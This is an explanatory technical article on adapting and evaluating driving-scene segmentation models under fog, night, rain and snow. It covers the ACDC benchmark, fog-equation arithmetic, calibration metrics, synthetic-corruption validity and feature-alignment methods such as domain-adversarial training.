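# Adapting and monitoring deployed vision models as weather and light change

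## What appearance drift is and what adaptation without labels means

Appearance drift is a change in how the same kinds of scene look to a camera, usually because the weather, light or season has changed. This causes problems for computer vision models because they learn from example images, and most well-known collections of driving images show clear days. A model that does well on those images often does much worse on the same roads in fog or after dark. The operator can usually get plenty of foggy and dark images, since the camera records them anyway, but has no correct answers (labels) for them. Adaptation without labels means fitting the model to the new conditions using those images and what it already learned from labelled ones.

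A fixed camera photographs the same street at noon, at dusk, at night and in fog. At noon the road is mid-grey, the parked cars have hard shadows, and a woman waiting at the crossing stands out against the wall behind her. At dusk the contrast is lower. At night most of the frame is close to black apart from headlights, windows and their reflections, and the woman is only slightly lighter than the wall. In fog the near kerb is still clear, but the wall has faded to an even pale grey. A careful annotator would draw the same labels on all four images because the road and the woman are in each one, even though almost every pixel value differs.

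For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) built something close to this on real roads. They drove Swiss routes in fog, at night, in rain or in snow, and again in clear daylight, then used GPS readings to pair the frames. This gave them 4,006 bad-condition images, each paired with a clear view of roughly the same scene. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average, or more than 13,000 hours for the set, and few teams can repeat that for each new place and season.

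### Kinds of shift

The source domain is the labelled training conditions (here, clear daytime), and the target domain is the unlabelled conditions in which the model must work. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. If x is an image and y is its correct label, the joint probability p(x, y) describes how often the two occur together. It can be factored as p(x)·p(y|x) or as p(y)·p(x|y). The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines the common types of shift by which factor differs between source and target.

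In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not, so the inputs look different while the correct label for any given input stays the same. An example is a model trained on clear-weather driving and then used in fog or snow.

In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change, but the distribution of appearances within each class, p(x|y), does not. For example, fewer children pass through a junction on a public holiday than on a school morning, but in the same light they look the same on both days.

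Concept shift leaves p(x) alone and changes p(y|x), so that the same input now calls for a different answer. Maharana and colleagues give the case of road-surface features that meant "safe" when dry and mean "unsafe" when wet. (Wet tarmac usually looks different from dry, so black ice may be the cleaner case: a camera can record nearly the same pixels for a road that grips and a road that does not.)

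These types overlap. A car looks different at night than at noon, so p(x|y) has changed too, which the survey calls conditional shift. Snow can also bring objects that the model has no class for, such as sledges, and most of the adaptation literature leaves out that case.

Most of the methods in the survey address covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right label for a given input does not. This case is attractive because everything the model learned from the source labels still holds, so a method only has to connect the new-looking inputs to the old ones.

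Real weather and light rarely change appearance alone. Fewer people walk on most streets at night, so darkness usually brings some label shift. In *SHIFT*, a simulated driving dataset, Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) varied the density of pedestrians and vehicles independently of weather and time of day, and covered all the combinations evenly. This is a good way to measure the effect of darkness on its own, but it removes a correlation that exists on real streets. That correlation can cause errors, because a method that forces the overall distribution of night data to match that of noon data will tend to detect pedestrians who aren't there.

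Fog and darkness also destroy information. For ACDC, annotators first labelled each bad-weather image by itself, leaving blank any pixel they could not assign to one class with certainty, and then revisited it using the clear-day image and the surrounding video. About 15% of pixels were blank after the first stage. The extra material settled half of those, and the other half never got a label. So roughly one pixel in thirteen has a correct label that a trained person cannot determine from the image alone.

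The assumption behind covariate shift also starts to fail here, at least for small regions. In clear-day training data, an even pale-grey patch is nearly always sky, but in fog it may be a building. Under snow, a white patch may be road or pavement, and Sakaridis and colleagues found that even models trained on labelled snow images confused the two. A model can still use context, for example to guess that a pale patch between two lit windows is probably wall. Adaptation can improve that kind of guess, but it cannot recover detail that never reached the sensor.

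### What the model produces and how to score it

Much of the evidence on driving comes from semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. ACDC has 19 classes, among them road, pavement, building, sky, person and car. The standard score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels where both the prediction and the truth have that class, divided by the number where at least one of them does. mIoU is the average of this ratio over all classes.

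In a toy image of 16 pixels, 12 are road and 4 are person. The model marks 3 pixels as person and gets 2 of them right.

- Person: 2 pixels agree, and 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 pixels are person in the truth, the prediction or both. The IoU is 2/5 = 0.40.
- Road: the model marks 13 pixels and gets 11 right, so the IoU is 11/(12 + 13 − 11) = 11/14 ≈ 0.79.
- The mIoU is the average of the two, about 0.59.

Counting correct pixels would have given 13 out of 16, or 81%, which makes a model that missed half of a pedestrian look much better. A model that labeled the whole image as road would still get 75% of pixels right, but its mIoU would drop to 0.375. A drawback of averaging over classes is that the train class counts as much as the person class.

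The network's first layers, called the encoder, turn pixels into features, which are lists of numbers describing each region of the image. The later layers turn features into classes. Many adaptation methods retrain only the encoder, so that a car at night yields features close to those of a car at noon.

### What unlabelled images can supply

Many encoders contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the features on a steady scale. For each feature channel, the layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale and offset. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. In ordinary service, the layer uses fixed averages from training, which for a clear-day model are noon averages. Suppose a channel that responds to edges has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 at noon, but mean 2 and standard deviation 1 at night. A fairly strong night-time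 edge with value 3 becomes (3 − 5)/2 = −1 under the noon averages, so the later layers receive it as a weak edge. Under the night averages it becomes +1. Recomputing μ and σ on night images needs no labels and less computation than almost any other adaptation. However, neighbouring video frames contain mostly the same objects, so the new averages may reflect those objects, such as a queue of lorries, as much as the night-time conditions. Maharana and colleagues list this among the known difficulties of adapting on a live stream.

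A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, used as if it were a true label. If the model gives a pixel in a dusk image a 92% probability of being a person, self-training labels the pixel "person" and trains the model on that label, commonly after discarding low-confidence predictions. This works when the remaining predictions are mostly right. Training on wrong predictions reinforces the mistakes, and the worse model then produces the next round of pseudo-labels. The survey calls the buildup of these mistakes over a long run error accumulation.

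Prediction entropy measures how spread out the model's class probabilities are: H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), summed over the classes c. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 prediction 0.47 and a 99/1 prediction 0.08. The formula uses only the model's output, so an engineer can compute entropy on any image, monitor it for signs of trouble, or train the model to reduce it.

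A model with low entropy is decisive but not necessarily right. Sakaridis and colleagues scored each model's confidence along with its classes, giving credit for low confidence on pixels that annotators could not read from the bad-weather image alone. They measured confidence by the highest class probability, which is closely related to entropy. DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network that they had trained on labelled images from all four conditions, scored 67.8. It scored 70.0 with confidence set to 100% everywhere and 73.3 with a perfect map of the unreadable pixels. Knowing which pixels were unreadable could therefore raise the score, but using the network's own probabilities gave a lower score than treating every pixel as certain. There is little reason to expect better from a model trained only on images taken at noon.

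### Four ways to prepare

The main options differ in the data they need and in whether the model goes on changing once it is in use.

| Way of preparing | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Does the model change in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on diverse data | Images from several conditions | None | No |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) before deployment | Source images | A collection from the target conditions, gathered in advance | No |
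| Gradual domain adaptation | Source images | Images from a series of in-between conditions, in order | Not if the steps end before deployment; yes if they continue on the road |
| Test-time adaptation | None beyond what trained the source model | Only the images arriving in service | Yes, often with every batch |

The methods in the first two rows produce a frozen model, so developers can test the exact model that will drive before they release it. But a frozen model cannot adapt to conditions that nobody planned for. UDA also needs the source and target images in the same place at the same time, and Maharana and colleagues note that privacy rules or limited bandwidth often prevent this. Test-time adaptation avoids both problems, but after a week of rain, nobody has tested the model that is on the road. Continual test-time adaptation belongs in the same row, but it must also handle conditions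 that keep changing, with no signal when they do.

A team can also combine the options by training on diverse data first and adapting afterwards, and it has little reason not to if it has the labels.

### Where the problem came from

Outdoor robotics researchers encountered appearance drift early, because a robot that drives the same route all year has to recognise it in every season. *Addressing Appearance Change in Outdoor Robotics with Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Wulfmeier, Bewley and Posner, 2017) describes the earlier remedies. Some researchers transformed the colours of an image to cancel the effect of lighting. Others matched whole sequences of images instead of single frames, or stored many "experiences" of one place under different conditions. One group used a learned method to redraw stored images as they would look in the current season.

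*Continuous Manifold Based Adaptation for Evolving Visual Domains* (Hoffman, Darrell and Saenko, 2014) defined the problem in terms that still apply. Labelled data are plentiful in the source domain, but target images arrive one at a time without labels, and their distribution keeps changing. The paper tested this with a fixed traffic camera in California that supplied a frame every three minutes through shadows, fog, snow and night. The classifier had to decide whether any car was in or approaching the intersection. It received 50 consecutive labelled images, covering two and a half hours, and then judged each later frame as it arrived. The method kept a compact running description of recent images, updated it with every frame, and realigned it with the training data each time. Earlier methods would have treated a whole window of time as one target domain, and so might have applied the same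 correction to sunshine, a snowstorm and darkness.

Over the next five days, this raised their better classifier's average precision (a score for how well it ranks busy frames above empty ones) from 80.4% to 84.3%. The gain over the first 24 hours was also about four points, but the margins of error were around three points each way, so the longer test is more convincing.

In 2017, the Oxford group recast appearance change as unsupervised domain adaptation for deep networks. Their encoder learns to make the two domains hard to tell apart and doesn't need matched pairs of images. A companion paper, *Incremental Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Continually Changing Environments* (Wulfmeier, Bewley and Posner, 2017), divided the change from morning to night into smaller steps.

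### Gradual and sudden change

Adapting in small steps helps only if conditions also change in small steps. Light mostly changes gradually at dusk, but it changes abruptly at a tunnel entrance, and a fog bank on a motorway can arrive within seconds. Hoffman and colleagues assumed that the target changes smoothly and left sudden changes to future work, although their own traffic camera switched to infrared at night. The Oxford sequence also changed abruptly when the street lights came on.

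Whether a change counts as gradual also depends on when the camera is running. If a car parks at four in the afternoon and starts again at nine that night, its camera records nothing at dusk, and the model's input changes from day to night between one frame and the next.

Gradual change has tended to be hard to see in research data. Sun and colleagues point out that real driving clips are short (20 seconds each in nuScenes and Waymo Open, two of the large collections), so conditions barely change within a clip and researchers see only the jump from one clip to another. Their simulated sequences run continuously from day to night, or from clear air into fog or rain, and back again. The usual protocol for continual test-time adaptation also changes conditions abruptly, switching to a new one after a fixed number of images. Later protocols blend neighbouring conditions, vary how long each one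 lasts, or bring old ones back, as night comes back every day. Methods that depend on the in-between images have an advantage only when change is gradual. Wulfmeier and colleagues say their method reduces to ordinary one-step adaptation when those images are missing or the change is a single step.

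## Measuring what weather and light cost a model

Before adapting a model, a team needs to know how much accuracy the model loses, in which conditions and on which classes. The cause of the loss also matters, because adaptation cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

### What each condition does to an image

Fog droplets scatter light. Some of the light on its way from an object to the camera leaves the path, and daylight from elsewhere enters it. The standard model for one pixel is

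I = J t + A (1 − t), with t = exp(−b d).

Here I is the brightness the camera records, J is the brightness it would record in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmittance t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance d (in metres) and on the attenuation coefficient b (per metre), which measures how dense the fog is.

For an object 50 m away, a thin fog with b = 0.005 gives t = exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.78, and a denser fog with b = 0.02 gives t = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. Suppose a coat has brightness 60 on the usual 0–255 scale, the wall beside it 110 and the fog 200. In clear air the coat and wall differ by 50. In the thin fog their brightnesses become about 91 and 130, a difference of 39, and in the denser fog about 148.5 and 166.9, a difference of 18. The fog adds the same amount of light to both, so the contrast between them is multiplied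 by exactly t, leaving 78% or 37% of it. At 100 m in the denser fog, 14% remains.

At night the main problem is too little light. Photons reach a pixel at random, and the count varies by roughly its own square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons therefore has about 1% noise, and one that collects 100 has about 10%. Raising the camera's gain brightens the noise along with the scene, and a longer exposure blurs anything that moves. Lamps also light small areas from unfamiliar directions, and no single exposure suits both a headlight and an unlit coat.

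Wet ground does more harm than rain streaks in the air. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding rain effects to clear street images one at a time and running two pretrained segmentation networks on the results. Reflections caused the largest drop in performance beyond that from streaks alone, and puddles caused a slight further decline. A wet road can show an upside-down building where the network's training images showed only tarmac. Drops on the lens or windscreen are a separate problem, since they distort whatever is behind them and may stay in place for many frames.

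Snow covers kerbs and lane markings and replaces the textures of road, pavement and grass with a uniform white surface. Falling flakes also hide small parts of the scene.

Glare from a low sun or oncoming headlights drives pixels to their maximum value, erasing the detail there. Light scattered inside the lens also spreads a pale veil over the rest of the frame, much like the A term in the fog equation.

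### From altered pixels to confident errors

The early layers of a network respond to local contrasts such as edges, so fog weakens their output directly. The edge channel in the earlier example had a noon mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so a strong edge with value 9 leaves the normalisation layer at +2 in clear air. If that edge is 50 m away in dense fog, its raw value falls to 3.3 and the layer outputs about −0.8. Many networks then set negative values to zero, so the later layers receive no signal from that edge. An edge 5 m from the camera keeps 90% of its contrast, and the layer outputs +1.6. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation for the whole frame would help, but the far edge would remain weaker than the near one.

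Researchers can measure this change inside the network by comparing its features for matching clear and foggy scenes, as Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026) did in *LiDSeg*. In dense rendered fog, the features of BiSeNetV2, a small real-time segmentation network, moved by an average distance of 0.343. With the paper's weather-robust add-on, also called LiDSeg, they moved by 0.186. Features also shift in large general-purpose encoders. In *LiDAR-Anchored Collaborative Distillation for Robust 2D Representations*, Jo, Ha and colleagues (2026) plotted features from DINOv2, a family of encoders trained without labels on a very large image collection. Features from clear and adverse images formed separate clusters, even after further training on driving data that included rain and night.

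The last step of a segmentation network turns class scores into probabilities, usually with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. With two classes, scores of 6 and 2 give the leading class 98%, and so do scores of 1 and −3, although the evidence for both classes is much weaker. The network usually has no output for "cannot tell", so it can assign a class a high probability even in a region with almost no evidence for any class.

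Clouds in satellite images are a closely related case. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compared several segmentation models' confidence with their accuracy, and some of the strongest models were consistently overconfident where clouds hid the ground.

### What ACDC measures

ACDC, still a standard test on real driving images, has 1,006 images taken at night and 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded each drive in only one of these conditions and kept only the stretches where it was intense. The scores therefore measure how models perform in fairly bad weather, but not on rainy nights, and there is no separate category for glare. The training, validation and test images come from different places, so a model cannot score well by memorising a street.

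Each image also has a mask marking the pixels whose label changed between the two annotation stages. Pixels still blank after the second stage do not count in the scores.

ACDC uses the same classes as Cityscapes, a large set of clear daytime street images from central Europe, so a model trained on one can run on the other. The table gives mIoU on ACDC's test images. The first three rows are the 2021 paper's source models, which were trained only on Cityscapes.

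| Network | Training labels | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | Clear daytime | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 38.0 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Clear daytime | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| HRNet | Clear daytime | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| HRNet | ACDC, all conditions | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| PIDNet-L with LiDSeg (2026) | ACDC, all conditions, after synthetic fog | 74.0 | 64.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 75.1 |

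HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes and 35.3 on ACDC, a loss of 45 points. DeepLabv2, an older network, fell from 65.1 to 38.0. A team choosing between them by clear-day scores would have picked HRNet, even though it scored lower in bad weather.

Weather may not explain all of that loss. Cityscapes used different cameras, and Sakaridis and colleagues labelled only the bad-weather image in each pair, so there is no clear-weather score from the same camera on the same streets. Another of their results suggests that the camera and location matter. DeepLabv3+ scored 25.0 at night after training on Cityscapes, but 46.0 after training on ACDC's rain images, none of which were taken at night. Some of that 21-point gain may come from the familiar camera and region, and some from learning to handle degraded images in general.

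The losses also differ greatly between classes. Over all four conditions, the clear-trained DeepLabv2 had an IoU of 44.2 for sky, 26.2 for pavement and 43.1 for person. Training the same network on ACDC's labels raised sky to 92.5 and pavement to 62.3, but person only to 51.1. Better labelling of sky can therefore raise mIoU a lot while doing little for pedestrians. In fog alone, the clear-trained network scored 31.3 on sky and 26.8 on buildings, as one would expect if it confuses distant grey walls with grey sky.

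Even a network trained with labels from the right condition has a different weak point in each. These are IoU scores for DeepLabv3+, trained and tested on one condition at a time:

| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 93.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 | 91.9 |
| Pavement | 77.4 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 70.9 |
| Building | 88.8 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 90.1 |
| Traffic sign | 71.7 | 54.4 | 75.9 | 74.5 |
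| Sky | 98.2 | 84.2 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| Person | 53.5 | 67.4 | 70.8 | 78.2 |
| Bicycle | 40.1 | 49.8 | 66.1 | 69.4 |

Night has the lowest average over all 19 classes, 59.2 against 68.7 for fog, but people and bicycles score lowest in fog. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute this to low contrast combined with small size. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels, and according to the fog equation, those pixels lose most of their contrast.

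### Why night remains the hardest

Five years of progress have changed the pattern very little. With ACDC labels, the best of the networks that Leta and colleagues built scored 78.6 in rain and 64.6 at night, a gap of 14 points. HRNet's gap in 2021 was about 12. (Much of the progress since then has gone into other goals, such as smaller networks and adaptation without labels.)

They attribute the gap to how darkness changes an image. Fog, rain and snow tend to alter all channels (the separate layers of numbers, such as red, green and blue) together. When they compared clear and degraded images, the changes in different channels had a correlation above 0.8 for these three conditions but only about 0.5 for night. At night, uneven lamplight and noise that varies with brightness don't follow one simple pattern that a network can learn to undo. This explains why their own method, which adjusts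 whole channels, does less well at night. The explanation is weaker for networks that work differently.

Darkness also hides more of a scene than fog, rain or snow does. If DeepLabv3+ had a perfect map of the pixels that people could not read, its confidence-aware score would rise by 7.9 points at night, compared with 4.4 in fog and 1.5 in rain or snow.

Jo and colleagues tested how much a larger DINOv2 encoder helps in rain and at night. They froze each encoder and trained one simple layer on top with all the labels from nuScenes, including those for rain and night. The smallest encoder scored 50.5 mIoU on clear days, 46.8 in daytime rain and 27.7 at night. The largest scored 55.8, 53.9 and 37.6, so it lost only 1.9 points in rain but 18.2 at night. Darkness did not prevent the researchers from obtaining labels, because the labels came from LiDAR, which uses its own laser light. Night streets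 contain a different mix of objects, which may explain part of the gap.

### Synthetic weather and real weather

Images of real bad weather are slow to collect, and a team cannot control how dense the fog is. Software can add weather to images that already have labels, as often and as heavily as the team likes. The original and altered images then differ only in the added effect, whereas two drives along the same route also differ in other ways. The drawback is that the test measures how the model performs in simulated weather, which may differ from real weather.

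The simplest tools apply generic corruptions such as blur, noise, frost or a pale haze. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on ACDC and on 15 such corruptions at the middle of five severity levels. Across the networks, the average synthetic score correlated with the ACDC score at 0.759. They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models.

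That seems fair for a rough ranking of networks, but the results for single conditions are much less even:

- Synthetic snow against real snow: 0.867
- Synthetic frost against real fog: 0.680
- Synthetic fog against real fog: 0.349
- Synthetic brightness against real night: 0.270

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction explains, which is about 12% for fog and about 7% for night. The night result is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. The fog corruption adds haze without regard to distance, so it misses the main feature of the fog equation. The frost corruption predicted results in real fog better than the fog corruption did, which suggests that a corruption's name is not a reliable guide to what it predicts. Even a high correlation shows only that networks that do well on one test tend to do well on the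 other, not how many points a given network will lose on a real road.

Rendered fog uses the equation and an estimate of the distance at each pixel. Foggy Cityscapes applies this method to ordinary Cityscapes images at b = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, so researchers can measure how the loss grows with density. In the comparison by Leta and colleagues, SegFormer, a transformer-based network, fell from 81.0 mIoU in clear air to 70.5, 66.1 and 62.3. DDRNet, a small real-time network, fell from 77.8 to 66.1, 62.2 and 56.1. For both networks, the lightest fog caused more than half of the total loss, even though it leaves an object at 50 m with 78% of its contrast. A person could still make out most of such an image easily, so much of the loss at that density probably comes from the model.

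These figures may still understate how much real fog reduces accuracy. DeepLabv3+ kept 61.6 mIoU in the densest rendered fog, but a DeepLabv3+ trained on clear-weather images scored 45.7 on the real fog in ACDC. The two results come from different training runs, scenes and cameras, so the 16-point difference is only suggestive. LiDSeg also scored lower in real fog. It scored about 74 in dense rendered fog, having trained on the same kind of rendering, and between 50 and 54 on two small sets of real fog images that were not in its training data.

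Rain is harder to render because much of its effect is on the ground. Tijink and colleagues built a renderer that adds reflections, puddles, mist and streaks at ten intensities, and compared segmentation scores on its images with scores on ACDC's images of real rain. For SegFormer, the two ranges of scores overlapped substantially. For two other networks, the rendered rain was harder than the real rain, especially at high intensity. Images from an older renderer that draws only streaks were far too hard, while images from two others gave scores close to those for clear weather. A team's estimate of how much rain harms its model can therefore depend heavily on the renderer it uses.

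Rendered rain can also look realistic and still be too easy for the networks. Human viewers rated one of the two renderers with this problem almost as highly as the new one. Training gives better evidence for the new renderer. With its rain in 30% of the training images, SegFormer's IoU on real rain rose by about 10 points for road and 13 for pavement, so the rendered wet surfaces must resemble real ones in some way that helps the network segment them. Tijink and colleagues do not model drops on the lens, which are common in ACDC.

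Synthetic tests are most useful for finding weaknesses early and for measuring how the effect of one condition grows with its severity. A team still needs real images to get a performance figure it can rely on for a real road.

### A measurement procedure

The most informative real test is to drive the same route in clear daylight and again in each condition of interest, with the same camera, mounting and settings. ACDC fell short here because its camera was outside the windscreen on clear days and at night but behind it in fog, rain and snow. The team can then use GPS to match the frames. Sakaridis and colleagues matched whole drives in order, which works better than picking the nearest point for each frame when a route loops back on itself. Labelling some of the clear frames as well gives a baseline from the same streets. Traffic will still differ between drives, and the team can measure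 the difference by counting the people and vehicles in each set.

Frames from one drive resemble each other, so a thousand frames from one foggy morning are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent frames. Spacing the frames out helps (ACDC set a minimum of 20 seconds or 50 metres), but using several drives on different days helps more.

A results table needs a row for each combination of condition and severity, and a column for each class that matters. Fog severity can be measured by visibility, the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. Under the fog equation this distance is about 3/b, so b = 0.005 means about 600 m and b = 0.02 about 150 m. Rain can be graded by rainfall per hour, and night by street-level illuminance. ACDC has no severity grades, so results on it cannot show how severe a condition must be before a model is no longer good enough.

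A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the pixels given 90% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts pixels into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of pixels. Suppose that 900 pixels have 99% confidence and 98% accuracy, while 100 have 80% confidence and 50% accuracy. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039, which is small despite the 0.30 gap in the second bin. *ValUES* (2024), a framework for testing uncertainty estimates in segmentation, gives every non-empty bin equal weight so that easy background pixels don't dominate. In this example, the result is (0.01 + 0.30)/2 = 0.155. *ValUES* also measures calibration separately on familiar and shifted data, the comparison needed to measure the effect of weather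 and light.

*On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022) found much larger calibration errors on wrong predictions than on correct ones in two transformer-based networks. Part of this gap comes from the method, because a group containing only mistakes has zero accuracy, so any confidence counts as error. The average confidence on wrong pixels is still worth reporting for each condition, because it indicates how often a confidence threshold would miss a mistake.

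The remaining task is to separate information that the weather destroyed from information that the model failed to use. One way is to repeat ACDC's two-stage annotation. Errors on pixels that annotators could label from the bad-weather frame alone are the model's failures. Errors on other pixels may be due to lost information, and better headlights, another sensor or a lower speed is more likely to reduce them than adaptation is.

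Another way is to train a reference model with labels from the target condition. Training with ACDC labels raised HRNet's score from 35.3 to 75.0 on the same test images, so about 40 points were recoverable. This estimate may be too low, because a stronger network might recover more, or too high, because a trained network can fill in hidden regions from learned street layouts. Even 100 labelled ACDC images, or about 330 hours of annotation, raised DeepLabv2 from 38.0 to 47.1, so at least nine points of its loss were not due to the weather itself.

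## Aligning features between clear-weather and bad-weather images

Fog and darkness shift a network's features. One remedy is to retrain the encoder until clear and bad-weather images produce features with the same distribution. A classifier trained on the clear-weather features should then also work on the bad-weather ones. This was the main approach to unsupervised domain adaptation for much of the 2010s.

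### The bound behind the idea

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. For two classes, and leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, the limit is

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The source error is the fraction of source images the classifier gets wrong. The divergence d depends on the family of classifiers that training could produce. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and ½d is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves.

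A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose the trained classifier is wrong on 5% of source images, and the best joint classifier is wrong on 2% of source images and 3% of target images. The two can disagree on at most 5 + 2 = 7% of source images. If ½d is 0.10, they disagree on at most 7 + 10 = 17% of target images. When the trained classifier is wrong on a target image, either the two disagree or both are wrong, so its target error is at most 17 + 3 = 20%. The formula gives the same total, 5 + 10 + (2 + 3) = 20%.

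Measuring λ requires target labels, but a team can estimate a quantity closely related to d without them. It trains a classifier to tell source images from target images and converts the classifier's error rate e into a distance, 2(1 − 2e). The distance is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing (e = 0.5) and 2 if it is always right (e = 0). Noon and midnight images are easy to separate by brightness, so on raw pixels the bound is typically too loose to rule out a target error of 100%.

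The argument for making features indistinguishable across domains is that an encoder that removes the signs of weather and light would lower d, while a head trained on source labels would keep the source error low. The argument assumes that λ stays small as the encoder changes, but training does not check that it does.

Alignment alone is also not enough, as an early experiment with text showed. Four years earlier, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had adapted a program that labels parts of speech from financial news to biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the distance between domains was 1.80 and the target error was 25%. Random combinations of those features cut the distance to 0.22 but lost much of the information about the words, so the error rose to 56%. A method that kept the useful structure reached a distance of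 0.21 and an error of 22%.

### Adversarial alignment, step by step

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues made the domain classifier part of the network's training. The network has three parts: an encoder, a task head that predicts classes from features, and the domain classifier, or discriminator, which outputs D(f), the probability that a feature f came from a source image.

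1. The encoder processes a batch of labelled clear images and unlabelled bad-weather images.
2. The head predicts classes for the clear images only. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct class, and this loss updates both the head and the encoder.
3. The discriminator's loss is −log D(f) for a source feature and −log(1 − D(f)) for a target feature. It updates the discriminator alone, which gets better at telling the domains apart.
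4. A separate adversarial loss, multiplied by a weight w, updates the encoder in the direction that makes the discriminator worse.

After training, the team discards the discriminator, so the adapted model costs no more to run than the source model.

The adversarial loss in step 4 comes in several versions. The minimax version is the discriminator's own loss with the sign flipped. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer as a simple way to apply it. The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by a negative number during backpropagation. The version that Wulfmeier and colleagues call the confusion loss swaps the domain labels instead, so the encoder's loss on a target feature is −log D(f).

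The gradients of the two losses push the encoder in the same direction but can differ greatly in size. The discriminator computes D from a logit z as D = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). For a target feature, the minimax loss is log(1 − D), whose slope with respect to z is −D. The slope of the confusion loss is −(1 − D). Early in training, the discriminator can often tell source features from target features easily. If it gives a target feature a 1% chance of being source, the gradient has size 0.01 under the minimax loss and 0.99 under the confusion loss. The minimax loss therefore gives the encoder almost no signal when its features are least aligned. Once D reaches 50%, both gradients have size 0.5.

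Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) warn in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* that training with swapped labels can oscillate if the features of both domains are moving, because the discriminator can respond to good alignment by reversing its predictions. They use the name "domain confusion" only for a third loss, which is lowest when the discriminator outputs 50%. Its gradient is 0.49 in the example and falls to zero at 50%. Their method avoids the oscillation by freezing the source encoder and training a second encoder, for target images only, to match it.

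### Matching statistics directly

A team can also penalise a fixed measure of the distance between the two sets of features instead of using a discriminator. This makes training simpler because there is no second network to train.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages. Suppose a channel takes the values 1 and 9 equally often at noon, and 4 and 6 equally often at night. Both averages are 5, so the means alone don't distinguish noon from night, but the averages of the squares are 41 and 26. MMD extends this idea by mapping each feature to a long list of derived quantities and comparing their averages, usually through a kernel function that avoids computing the list explicitly. With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

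CORAL (correlation alignment) matches the features' covariances, which measure how much each channel varies and how pairs of channels vary together. Tzeng and colleagues describe the deep-network version as matching means too. Recomputing the averages in a batch normalisation layer, as described earlier, is a related but more limited method that treats each channel separately. Matching covariances needs more data because 512 channels have over 130,000 distinct variances and covariances, and a small batch gives poor estimates of them.

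The choice of distance matters less than it might seem, because all of these distances are zero for an encoder that outputs the same constant for every image. Only the task loss on source images rules out such an encoder, and that loss does not constrain how the encoder maps target images.

### Changing the images instead

Appearance translation changes the pixels of labelled clear images so that they look as if they were taken in fog or at night, then trains the model on the results with the original labels. It usually uses two generators, one that turns day images into night images and one that does the reverse, each with a discriminator that compares its output with real images. Training the generators doesn't require matched day and night images of the same scene. A cycle-consistency loss penalizes differences between an image and the version that has passed through both generators, which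 discourages the generators from altering the content. CyCADA (2018) combines this kind of translation with feature alignment.

Fourier domain adaptation needs no generator. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The amplitudes of the longest waves carry much of the overall brightness and colour, while the phases carry most of the layout. The method replaces the amplitudes of the longest waves in a clear image with those from a bad-weather image, then converts the result back into an image. This takes little computation and leaves most edges where they were. However, as with the generic fog corruption, the effect does not depend on how far away objects are.

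In *Don't Worry About the Weather*, Porav, Bruls and Newman (2019) altered the images fed to existing segmentation and place-recognition models and left the models unchanged. They ran the models on images from an overcast drive through Oxford and saved the outputs as approximate labels. They then used generators to redraw the drive in seven other conditions, including night, snow and low sun. For each condition, they trained a small network, called an input adapter, to alter the redrawn images until the models gave the same outputs as on the originals. In deployment, a classifier picks which adapter to use, and it was right 91% of the time.

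Across these conditions and an eighth added later, the adapters raised average segmentation mIoU from 38.4 to 58.9. On rainy-night images, it rose from 8.6 to 56.3. But the test images came from the same generators as the training images, and models produced the labels. A generator that darkens a daytime picture may also keep detail that a real camera would lose at night. On BDD100K, an American driving dataset that has hand-drawn labels and was not used in training, the adapters raised mIoU from 40.7 to 45.0.

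The place-recognition tests, which used real images in every condition, support the lower estimate for night. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect system, rose from 0.39 to 0.74 in glare but only from 0.001 to 0.037 at night.

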